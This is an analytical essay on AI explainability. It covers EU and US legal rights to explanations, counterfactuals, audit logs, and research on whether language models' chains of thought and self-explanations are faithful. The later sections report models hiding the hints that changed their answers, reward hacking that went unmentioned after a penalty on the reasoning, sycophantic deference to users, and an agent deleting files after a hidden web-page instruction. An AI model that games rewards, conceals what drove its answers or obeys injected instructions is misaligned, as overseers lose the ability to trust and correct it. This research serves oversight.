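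Part of the reason may be that the predictors overreacted to small changes in the question. When a model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without explanations and in 12% to 20% with them. Any sensible account of the main factors could probably correct some of these errors. The researchers emphasise the small but consistent advantage of a model's own explanations, between 1.7 and 4.3 points, which they see as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. An advantage of that size supports a much weaker claim about faithfulness than the full gain would.

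Hong and Roth say that an explanation can improve prediction while being post hoc or merely persuasive. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know how a chatbot will answer a similar question, but it matters to an engineer looking for a fault.

### What if the predictor needs no explanation?

A strong predictor may do well without help, in which case even a true explanation will seem useless. In the February study, the three weaker predictors gained 11 to 12 points from explanations and the two stronger ones only about 5. The normalised gain still differs, at about 34% for Qwen3-32B, the weakest predictor, and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest. Gemini was right more often without explanations (79.4%) than Qwen was with them (76.9%).

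One reply is that usefulness always depends on the recipient. A town map is useful to a visitor and nearly useless to a longtime resident, though it is equally accurate for both. On this view, researchers should test explanations on the people who will receive them, or at least on predictors with similar knowledge. This is reasonable, but it means that a simulatability score depends on the predictor as well as the explanation. A company could make its explanations look better by choosing a weaker predictor, so it should report which predictor it used and how well that predictor did without the explanations.

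Another reply is that predicting a system's behaviour is different from knowing how to change it. Someone who had run the randomNum prompt 30 times could predict that Gemma would probably get the range wrong again, but would not know from this how to prevent the error.

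## Explanation for accountability: reasons to contest and records to audit

A person who was refused a loan may be able to predict another refusal from the same lender, but this does not help them challenge the decision. People concerned with accountability want explanations to help someone find a wrong decision and get it corrected, but they disagree about how. Some want organisations to give affected people reasons that they can contest. Others put more trust in activity records and tests of how a system's decisions turn out, because experts can check these without relying on the organisation's account.

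### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in court documents as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her a poor credit risk. Her case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on how much an organisation must tell someone about an automated decision.

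The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in significant decisions that a computer makes without human involvement. D&B gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how D&B had reached the score. D&B provided nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already told her enough.

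CK went back to court, where it emerged that the information was probably also false. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, whereas the actual profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court listed what D&B should disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

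The expert added that CK could check this information only if she also had a list of the scores D&B had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the EU court how much of this she could demand.

### What the Court required

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used. A complicated system does not excuse the company from this duty. The Court reasoned that people must understand the reasons for an automated decision to contest it effectively, as the GDPR entitles them to do.

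The Court rejected both a bare formula and a detailed description of every step, because an explanation must be concise and intelligible. Much of the expert's list would therefore be a poor explanation for CK, though useful to an auditor. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might instead accept a counterfactual explanation of how far different personal data would have changed CK's result.

The words "actually applied" rule out a reason that merely sounds appropriate. The Court said that D&B had to explain how it reached the actual result and why that result differed from the one it had given CK. By contrast, the ISO/IEC technical specification also accepts a justification that played no part in the decision.

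However, the Court did not say that an explanation must contain enough information for the recipient to verify it. The Vienna court had warned that without such a requirement companies could give incorrect information. The ruling on trade secrets provides a partial safeguard. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would expose a trade secret, and the Court held that such a blanket exclusion breaches EU law. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores.

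An official can therefore compare the company's explanation with its formula even if the claimant never sees the formula. This is a reasonable compromise, but the authority or court needs the time and expertise to make the comparison. It is also slow. The EU ruling came more than five years after CK won in Austria, and it only told the Vienna court how to interpret the law. IEEE 7001's "brief and immediate explanation" serves a very different need.

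### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions that a computer makes alone. The EU's AI Act adds a right for decisions that people make with the help of a high-risk AI system. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organisation using the system must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

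The Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that score creditworthiness, select job applicants, mark students' work or help to assess asylum claims. Article 86 excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as those that help manage a power supply. Article 86 would not cover Gemma's wrong answer about randomNum either, because explaining a script to a programmer is not on the list. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so CK would still have to rely on the GDPR.

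On the wording of the law, the right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other rules through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the main rules for listed systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

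A lender could argue that it owes nobody an explanation yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. Another provision exempts most high-risk systems already in use before those rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank with an old credit-scoring system might rely on either point, and a court would have to decide whether the bank was right.

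The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for a right to explanation in the AI Act. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC argues that an explanation should help people recognise breaches of the law, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and then complain to a supervisory authority. BEUC also wants organisations to explain decisions without being asked and to give reasons when they refuse to explain one.

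Reasons for a refusal would be a modest but useful addition. Expecting explanations to reveal breaches is less realistic. A bank may not know that its supplier trained a model on biased data, and if it does, it has an obvious motive to leave this out. Complaints also require a working authority. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) appeared, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had formally notified the Commission of a contact point for their authorities, and three other countries were awaiting final national decisions.

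### The US duty to give specific reasons

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required US lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

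The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. "You did not reach our qualifying score" is not specific enough. But the official commentary on the regulation says that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is acceptable. It also says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

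In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator responsible for these rules, said that lenders could not avoid the duty to give reasons by using an algorithm too complex for them to explain. The Bureau can withdraw this guidance, but Congress wrote the duty into the Act, and it remains law in 2026. In November 2025 the Bureau proposed narrowing other parts of Regulation B, including its treatment of policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, but the proposal left this duty unchanged.

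US law and the EU ruling therefore both require the real reasons, but US law requires much less detail. A short list of factors is easy to produce and read, but an applicant may still not know whether their income was £100 or £20,000 too low.

### A loan refusal worked through a counterfactual

In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed a way to provide that detail without disclosing the model. The lender would tell the applicant the smallest change to their data that would have led to approval. Wachter and her colleagues wanted this to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change next time.

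Suppose a lender uses the invented formula below, with income and debt in thousands of pounds, and approves anyone who scores at least 60.

```
score = 2 × income − 4 × debt + 4 × years at current address
```

Maya earns £30,000 and has lived at her address for two years. The lender's records show that she owes £8,000. Her score is 60 − 32 + 8 = 36, so the lender refuses her application. She needs 24 more points, which she could get from a higher income, a smaller debt or more time at her address.

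To find the smallest change, the lender has to compare pounds with years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that factor typically varies between people. Their full method searches for an altered set of data, x′, that minimises this expression:

```
λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)
```

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the real and altered data. The search increases the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. For Maya's lender, a score of 60 is enough, and the search is limited to the choices in this table. The figures for typical variation are also invented.

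| Change that would lead to approval | Size of change | Typical variation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from £30,000 to £42,000 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| Time at address from 2 years to 8 | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Debt from £8,000 to £2,000 | 6 | 3 | 2.0 |

The income change has the shortest distance, so the lender tells Maya, "If your income had been £42,000, we would have offered you the loan." This explanation is short, true and specific, and it does not reveal the formula. It also seems to be the kind the Court of Justice of the European Union had in mind.

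### What the counterfactual leaves out

Now suppose the debt record is wrong. Maya owes £2,000, and the other £6,000 belongs to someone with the same name. With the correct figure, she would have scored exactly 60 and received the loan. The counterfactual doesn't reveal the error and might lead her to look for a better-paid job instead of disputing the record. The Court dealt with this problem by pointing to a separate GDPR right, which lets people see the data held about them and check that it is correct, so Maya would need to use both rights.

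A US notice might have been more useful to her. One method in the commentary on Regulation B compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. If those people earned £38,000, owed £6,000 and had lived at their address for two years, Maya would be 16 points behind on income, 8 behind on debt and level on residence. The notice would list income and debt, which would give her a reason to check what the lender thought she owed, though it would not give her a target.

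Wachter and colleagues recommended offering people several counterfactuals, which would also alert Maya to the debt. But the lender would still decide which ones to show and how to measure distance. If it had used a different figure for typical variation in income, it might have told her about her time at her address instead.

Advice based on a counterfactual can also fail. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2020), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that when people act to change one factor, they may change others too. If Maya moved to another city for a job that paid £42,000, her time at her address would fall to zero. Her score would be 84 − 32 + 0 = 52, and the lender would refuse her again. The lender might also have changed its formula by then.

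The most important omission concerns fairness. Maya might object to the use of time at an address, since it could disadvantage young people and recent immigrants, but she cannot learn from the counterfactual about income that the lender considers time at an address. Counterfactuals do sometimes expose such problems. When Wachter and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicted law students' grades, some counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, which showed that the predictions depended on it. But the method does not test for discrimination, and its inventors acknowledged that counterfactuals do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess a model for bias. That evidence has to come from examining many decisions together.

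### The ethical black box

Supporters of records often take aviation as their model. After a crash, investigators can use the aircraft's flight recorder instead of depending on the airline's explanation. Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*, proposed an equivalent for robots and other autonomous systems. It would continuously record what the system sensed and relevant details of its internal state. They argued that investigators would need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident, and therefore who was responsible.

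Winfield later chaired the working group for IEEE 7001, whose levels for accident investigators follow the same idea. These levels are cumulative, unlike those for users. The table's middle column gives the shortened version for robots that Winfield and colleagues published in 2021, and its right-hand column gives an invented example in which a care robot knocks someone over.

| Level | Requirement | What investigators would have |
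|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Witnesses and the damaged robot |
| 1 | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident | Video of the robot hitting the person |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements | "14:02:07, object 0.6 m ahead; command: fetch tea; speed 0.4 m/s" |
| 3 | A log in an existing open or industry format that also includes high-level decisions | "14:02:07, decision: continue to kitchen" |
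| 4 | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions | "Reason: object classified as curtain" |
| 5 | Tools that help investigators visualise the log | A replay of the robot's path with its decisions marked |

In this example, investigators would learn from level 3 that the robot chose to continue, but they would need level 4 to know to examine the vision system. Winfield and colleagues expected level 4 to be difficult because the logger needs access to the robot's internal control processes, which manufacturers do not normally make available to outside software. Level 3 was also a problem because in 2021 there was no standard log format for robots in general.

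Neither of their two worked examples reaches level 4. The robot teddy bear meets level 2 only because its designers added a recorder after a risk assessment found that accidents would otherwise be almost impossible to investigate. The hospital vacuum cleaner needs level 3. Its designers consider levels 4 and 5 unnecessary because it has few behaviours and does not learn. This is sensible, but it implies that level 4 matters most for complex systems that learn, which are also the systems where it is hardest to achieve.

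Level 4 is straightforward for a belief-desire-intention agent but not for a neural network, which has no stored reasons to log. A designer could log a language model's chain of thought instead, but it may be unfaithful, and a time stamp only shows when the model wrote it. Level 4 therefore has the same problem of unfaithfulness that many people hoped to avoid by using records.

### Records of what an agent did

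The case for records is stronger for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as web browsers and databases. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, note that methods such as feature attribution explain a single prediction, whereas people need to know why an agent chose a sequence of actions. They expect legal compliance to depend more on reconstructing the agent's inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting its chain of thought.

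One of their examples of a failure is an agent that deletes active files because they match the word "old". If a company had to find out who was responsible, a good record would contain the employee's instruction, the list of files the agent found, any request for approval and the command that deleted the files. If the employee had asked the agent to delete everything with "old" in its name, they would be mostly at fault. If the agent had read a web page with a hidden instruction to delete the files, the company would have to look for an attacker. The company could distinguish these cases from the record, without asking the agent about its motives.

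The record would be less helpful if the instruction had been "clear out the old files" and nobody had interfered. It would show that the agent searched for names containing "old" instead of checking dates, but not why. Logged approvals can also mislead, because they may show that an employee clicked "approve" but not that they read the list. Syed and colleagues name approval fatigue as a risk of systems that rely on people to authorise actions.

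Their prediction about compliance is a judgement based on a review of other research, and no court or regulator appears to have tested it. It is plausible, partly because the AI Act has no separate rules for agents. But the two European rights to explanation still concern reasons. If an agent rejected a job applicant, the applicant would find a list of its tool calls no easier to understand than CK would have found D&B's formula.

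The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but the EU has postponed this requirement. If Article 86 already applies, an employer might have to explain a decision more than a year before the Act requires the system to record how the decision came about.

### Testing outcomes instead of explaining them

Some researchers would go further and rely mainly on evidence that a system works. The philosopher Alex John London argued for this in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. They used these drugs because experience and trials showed that they helped. London argued that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation can be a worse guide than careful testing. He would judge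 an AI system by its accuracy and reliability for a particular use.

In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argued that doctors cannot use current explanation methods, such as heat maps over X-rays, to decide whether to trust a system's output for an individual patient. They recommended validating systems thoroughly on varied groups of patients, and thought explanations were more useful to developers and auditors looking for faults in a system as a whole.

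Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that they often performed worse on images from hospitals outside the training data. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. They may have used this as a clue, since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. Testing at other hospitals revealed the problem, which a doctor reading an explanation of one X-ray would probably have missed.

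The comparison with drugs has limits. A drug stays chemically the same after its trial, whereas a software company may update its model every few months, and hospitals change their scanners and procedures. Doctors also know a good deal about what a drug is made of and how the body processes it, even when they don't understand how it works.

Tests can also share the faults of the data a model learned from. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records, because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. A system that used the pattern to send asthma patients home could have killed some of them. A test on more records from the same hospitals would have counted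 the pattern as correct. The researchers noticed it because they could read the model's rules, which supports Rudin's recommendation of readable models.

London's supporters could answer that a proper trial would detect the error by measuring what happened to patients after doctors used the system. That is true, but some patients might be harmed first, and reading the rules was cheaper and safer. This is a strong reason to use explanations when choosing which systems to test, though it does not show that explanations can replace the test.

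Outcome testing is harder for loans than for medicine because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The lender can still test whether the model refuses some groups more often than others, which a single applicant cannot discover from an explanation. But even excellent test results would not help Maya, since a model that is accurate for 99% of applicants can still refuse her because of someone else's debt.

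### Using a record to check a reason

Supporters of contestable reasons object that a log shows what happened but not why. CK could have received a perfect record of the data D&B collected and the score it calculated and still not known what counted against her. A record also mainly helps people who can obtain and interpret it, such as accident investigators, who have legal powers and technical training. Most people who are refused a phone contract have neither.

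Supporters of records object that a reason given to a claimant may be a justification that played no part in the decision. In CK's case, for example, D&B's account of equal weighting apparently led to a different result from the one that lost her the contract. An organisation that expects a complaint also has an incentive to choose the reason that is easiest to defend, and the claimant may then spend months contesting a reason that didn't affect the decision.

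Both objections are sound for reasons and records used separately. If Maya's lender keeps her data and the exact version of its model, an auditor can enter an income of £42,000 and see whether the model approves her. The auditor can also notice the £8,000 debt and ask where it came from. The Court of Justice of the European Union made a similar check possible by requiring companies to show an authority or court the information they claim is secret.

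This kind of check is easy with a fixed formula, which always gives the same score for the same data. With a language model, an auditor would have to run the original and altered prompts many times, as Karvonen and colleagues did for the randomNum error. Agents are even harder to check, because the web pages and files they read may have changed since the original run. An auditor could rerun an agent's task only if the record included everything its tools had returned, which would often include other people's personal data.

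## Whether a model's own account of its behaviour can be believed

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will reply within seconds, in plain words and at almost no cost. Few people can rerun the model dozens of times or trace the activity inside it, so a self-explanation is the easiest way to provide the "brief and immediate explanation" that IEEE 7001 calls for. Checking whether the reply is true is much harder, and most of the research on this tests a different kind of text from the one the standard calls for.

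### Reasoning before the answer and an account after it

In the randomNum example, Gemma wrote its steps before summarising the range, but it would answer "why did you say 2 to 9?" after giving that summary.

A model chooses each word based on the text so far, so a chain of thought can help produce the answer that follows it. An explanation given after the answer cannot have helped produce it. It may still be true, but it may also just be the one people usually give for such an answer, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had carried the 1.

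IEEE's level 3 concerns past activity, so it calls for the account a model gives afterwards. Most experiments test the reasoning a model writes before it answers, probably because researchers can edit or delete that reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Their results are relevant to level 3, but a model's reasoning could mention a cause that the model leaves out when a user later asks for an explanation.

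### How the hint experiment works

In the best-known test of a chain of thought, researchers add something to the prompt to influence the model's answer and check whether the model mentions it. Suppose the model has to choose the gas that plants take in for photosynthesis from A (oxygen), B (carbon dioxide), C (nitrogen) and D (helium).

1. Researchers ask the question normally. The model writes out its reasoning and answers B.
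2. They pick one of the other options at random, say C, and add a line to the prompt: "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. They ask again. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint changed its answer. Otherwise they drop the case.
4. They check whether the new chain of thought mentions the hint. Another language model usually does this checking, because there can be thousands of cases.

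A chain of thought that reads "the professor is probably right, so I'll choose C" passes the test. One that reads "plants need nitrogen to grow, so the answer is C" fails, because the answer depended on the professor's opinion, which the chain of thought leaves out.

Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) made the method widely known. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin's team showed that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert regularly changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. The models they tested are now several generations old.

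In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the experiment with reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in about 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of candour.

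### Results from newer models

Young tested the same six types of hint on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, most of them newer than DeepSeek-R1. The study covered 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, in 39.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

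How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged a user's or expert's opinion in 53.9% of cases, but acknowledged following an earlier answer in only 35.5%. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. How often a model acknowledges one kind of influence is therefore a poor guide to how often it will acknowledge another.

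The higher scores do not prove that models in general have become more open. Young did not test Claude or any other closed model, and the result depends on the grading method. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Still, grading alone cannot explain a range from 40% to 90%, so the choice of model clearly matters.

### Is an explanation unfaithful if it leaves out the hint?

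Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiment confuses unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. A network spreads its computation over a vast number of operations, so any account of it in sentences must omit some of it. A chain of thought that leaves out the professor may still accurately report other influences on the answer.

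They ran the experiment on three small models and found, like earlier researchers, that it classed at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful. They then tested the same chains in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the chain must have contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In another test, they trained the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the chains they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

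Zaman and Srivastava also collected 128 responses to each question. They estimated the chance that, among several responses that followed the hint, at least one would mention it. For the professor's hint, the chance with 16 responses was close to 90% for a small Gemma model. They take this as a sign that the model often had the hint available to report and left it out for brevity. The chance stayed below 50% for the other two models. For hints placed in metadata or marked with black squares, extra responses made little difference.

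Their last argument is that a hint can act through a chain of thought that never mentions it. In the photosynthesis example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write a sentence about plants needing nitrogen, which might then lead it to choose C. The chain of thought would then be part of the cause of the answer, rather than something added after the decision was made.

Defenders of the hint experiment can answer most of this. A user reads one explanation, not 16. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be:

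```
1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 ≈ 0.89
```

A score of nearly 90% is therefore possible even when a model leaves out the hint 87% of the time. The tests that delete or unlearn reasoning also measure whether the text affected the answer, not whether it described the cause correctly. The sentence about nitrogen would pass these tests if it helped produce the wrong answer, even though it would mislead readers.

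The point about brevity is stronger, since every short explanation omits something. But in these cases the model omitted what changed its answer, and that would be a critical cause under Barez and colleagues' completeness criterion. Someone who asked "why did you say C?" would most want to know about the professor.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that people can read too much into the results. If a model acknowledges 25% of hints, that does not mean 75% of its ordinary explanations are false. The experiment uses artificial prompts, counts only cases where the hint changed the answer, and checks for a single cause. It measures how often a reader would learn about a decisive influence of this type, but not how accurate the rest of the reasoning is. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all of that reasoning is accurate.

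### Written reasoning matters more on hard tasks

Two studies from September 2026 examine when the text of a chain of thought affects the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They put an error into one step (for example, changing a 2 to a 7), deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The written step clearly controlled the result only in the last case.

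The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B, an older and smaller relative of the model in the randomNum example.

| Questions | Normal accuracy | Errors that led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

These rows are not strictly comparable, because Jia and Mu changed numbers in the maths problems but inserted false statements into the others. They therefore also changed numbers in a set of hard arithmetic problems, where 64.5% of the errors led to a wrong answer. The pattern was similar for a Llama model, where about 12% of the errors led to a wrong answer on the school problems and 78% on the hard arithmetic. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed errors much less often, even on hard problems.

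The figure for hard reasoning problems is probably too high. Two people checked a sample of those cases and judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of them. The arithmetic figure should be more reliable, because a program can easily check whether a number is right. All three models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and Jia and Mu did not test whether the pattern holds for much larger ones.

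A likely explanation is that a model can solve an easy problem without its written steps but needs them for a hard one. This fits the randomNum case, where Gemma's summary contradicted its own simple arithmetic. If so, a chain of thought is better evidence of how a model solved a hard problem than an easy one, though still not proof. Jia and Mu tested whether the text influences the answer, but not whether it describes what happens inside the network. A model can rely on its written steps while leaving out the hint that led it to write them.

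### Steps that look important and steps that are

Even when a chain of thought affects the answer, readers may not be able to tell which part of it did. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered by stopping a model before and after the step and letting it finish 50 times from each point:

```
importance = share reaching the original answer from after the step
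           − share reaching the original answer from before the step
```

While checking its work on one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar remarks. The remark that there might be an error in the setup had no effect. The other, that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, led the model to find a wrong sign and raised its chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

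Only about 1.8% of steps clearly mattered in the small Qwen model that Du and colleagues studied most closely. When they asked larger language models to find these steps by reading the text, the best one scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Training models for the task helped, mostly with responses that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the trained models rated highest, 55% to 60% actually mattered in wrong responses, but only 8% to 16% did in correct ones.

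A user who reads a long chain of thought and picks out the step that seems decisive will therefore often be wrong. However, the measure gives a score of zero to a necessary step that the model would write every time, because stopping just before the step changes nothing. A step with a low score did not change where the model was heading, but the answer may still depend on it.

Du and colleagues also used their measure to study the effect of hints on 100 moral questions. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that mattered. With a hint, only 15% did, because the model was usually certain to give the suggested answer before it began to reason. At least for this model, this weakens the argument that unacknowledged hints act through the reasoning.

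### Training models to report what influenced them

If models often leave real causes out of their explanations, developers might train them to include those causes. Hase and Potts (2026) tried this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using models of up to 235 billion parameters. They trained the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, not the explanations it gives afterwards.

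1. The model answers a question with a hint in the prompt, and answers it again without the hint.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought from the hinted version and predicts the answer to the version without the hint.
3. If the simulator is wrong, the original model rewrites its chain of thought to state how the hint affected it, or that it had no effect, until the simulator predicts correctly.
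4. Training makes the rewritten version more likely and the original one less likely.

In one example, a woman asked whether it was wrong to eat a doughnut her husband had been saving, and the prompt added that the user thought it was not. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user both before and after training, but it acknowledged deferring to the user only after training. Before training, its reasoning mentioned the user's opinion but justified the answer only by calling the act minor. Afterwards, its reasoning stated that people would typically judge the act unacceptable but that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

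Hase and Potts scored the models on how well the simulator detected the influence of hints. A model that blamed every hint would score zero, as would one that never mentioned any. Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points on a set of general knowledge questions. On a set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low rate of false alarms shows that the model had not simply learned to mention hints whenever it saw them.

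Training improved the simulator's predictions much less, by about 2 points, when the changed question contained no hint. For these tests, a language model rewrote each question, for example to ask about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. On two of the four datasets, even this small improvement came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from its reasoning becoming more informative.

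The training carried over to new hints of the same type. Qwen3-235B's score on hints absent from the training rose from 35% to 70%. But training on hints did not improve results on the rewritten questions, or vice versa. Training on hints also raised the score only from 53% to 57% for hints that argued against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt marking one option as incorrect.

These results suggest that developers can train a model to report a kind of influence that they have thought of and can plant in a prompt. They have not yet shown that they can train it to report whatever causes its answers. The randomNum error came from two parameter names that nobody had planted, so a model would need this more general ability to tell a user what caused the error.

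### When training penalises openness

Training can also push explanations in the opposite direction. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from a run in which mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Someone who read only the chains of thought would have concluded that the model was behaving better.

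In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This makes the penalty the most likely cause. Google analysed an existing run instead of designing an experiment, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the finding as an example of why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

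Hase and Potts rewarded a model for reporting an influence correctly, whether or not the influence was a good one, whereas the accidental penalty applied when a model mentioned a shortcut, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning the shortcut. The same could happen to the explanations that users request. If a company trained its chatbot on users' ratings, and users disliked hearing "I guessed" or "I agreed because you seemed sure", the chatbot would probably learn to give better-sounding reasons.

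### From the reasoning to the reply

Many users see only a model's final reply, which can disclose much less than the reasoning behind it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examines 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. A program searched the reasoning and the reply separately for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

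| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and reply | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest score for acknowledging hints in Young's other study, but in 92.5% of cases in this one it used words related to the hint in its reasoning and left them out of its reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did not use such words in any of its 819 replies. Models left out a professor's opinion less often than information that appeared to have been leaked or stolen. For the leaked or stolen information, they used related words in the reasoning but not in the reply in 62.7% of cases.

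Searching for words is a crude method because it counts a chain of thought that considers the professor's opinion and rejects it as an acknowledgement, and because common words such as "source" and "pattern" will appear in long texts by chance. Some models may also have chosen the wrong answer regardless of the hint. The true gap between reasoning and replies may therefore be smaller, but these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

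Nobody had asked the models why they gave these replies. A model might mention the professor if asked. Designers could also give the model its earlier reasoning when a user asks for an explanation, because that reasoning often contains the relevant cause. These studies tested neither possibility.

### Explanations that people ask for

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) came closer to what level 3 requires. They asked models to explain their classifications and checked each explanation by running the model again. In one example, Llama 2 answered no when asked whether a candidate with a biology degree was a good fit for a senior software engineering job. The researchers asked it for a small edit to the CV that would change its answer to yes, and it replaced the biology degree with one in computer science. They then gave it the edited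 CV in a new session, and it answered yes.

The new session is essential. In the original conversation, the model might say yes only because the user had just asked for an edit with that result.

Madsen and colleagues also asked models to list the words that a classification depended on, then removed those words and checked whether the model could still classify the text. The results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation. On film reviews, edits were the most faithful explanations for Llama 2, while lists of important words were the most faithful for Mistral. For the largest Llama 2 model, edits worked only on film reviews. Madsen and colleagues concluded that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

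These models are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are out of date. The method is still useful, but passing the test is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any competent model can turn a bad review into a good one, and the new version will get a different classification whatever the model relied on the first time. The edited CV shows that a computer science degree would have been enough for a yes, but not that the biology degree was the main reason for the no, since adding ten years of experience might have worked too.

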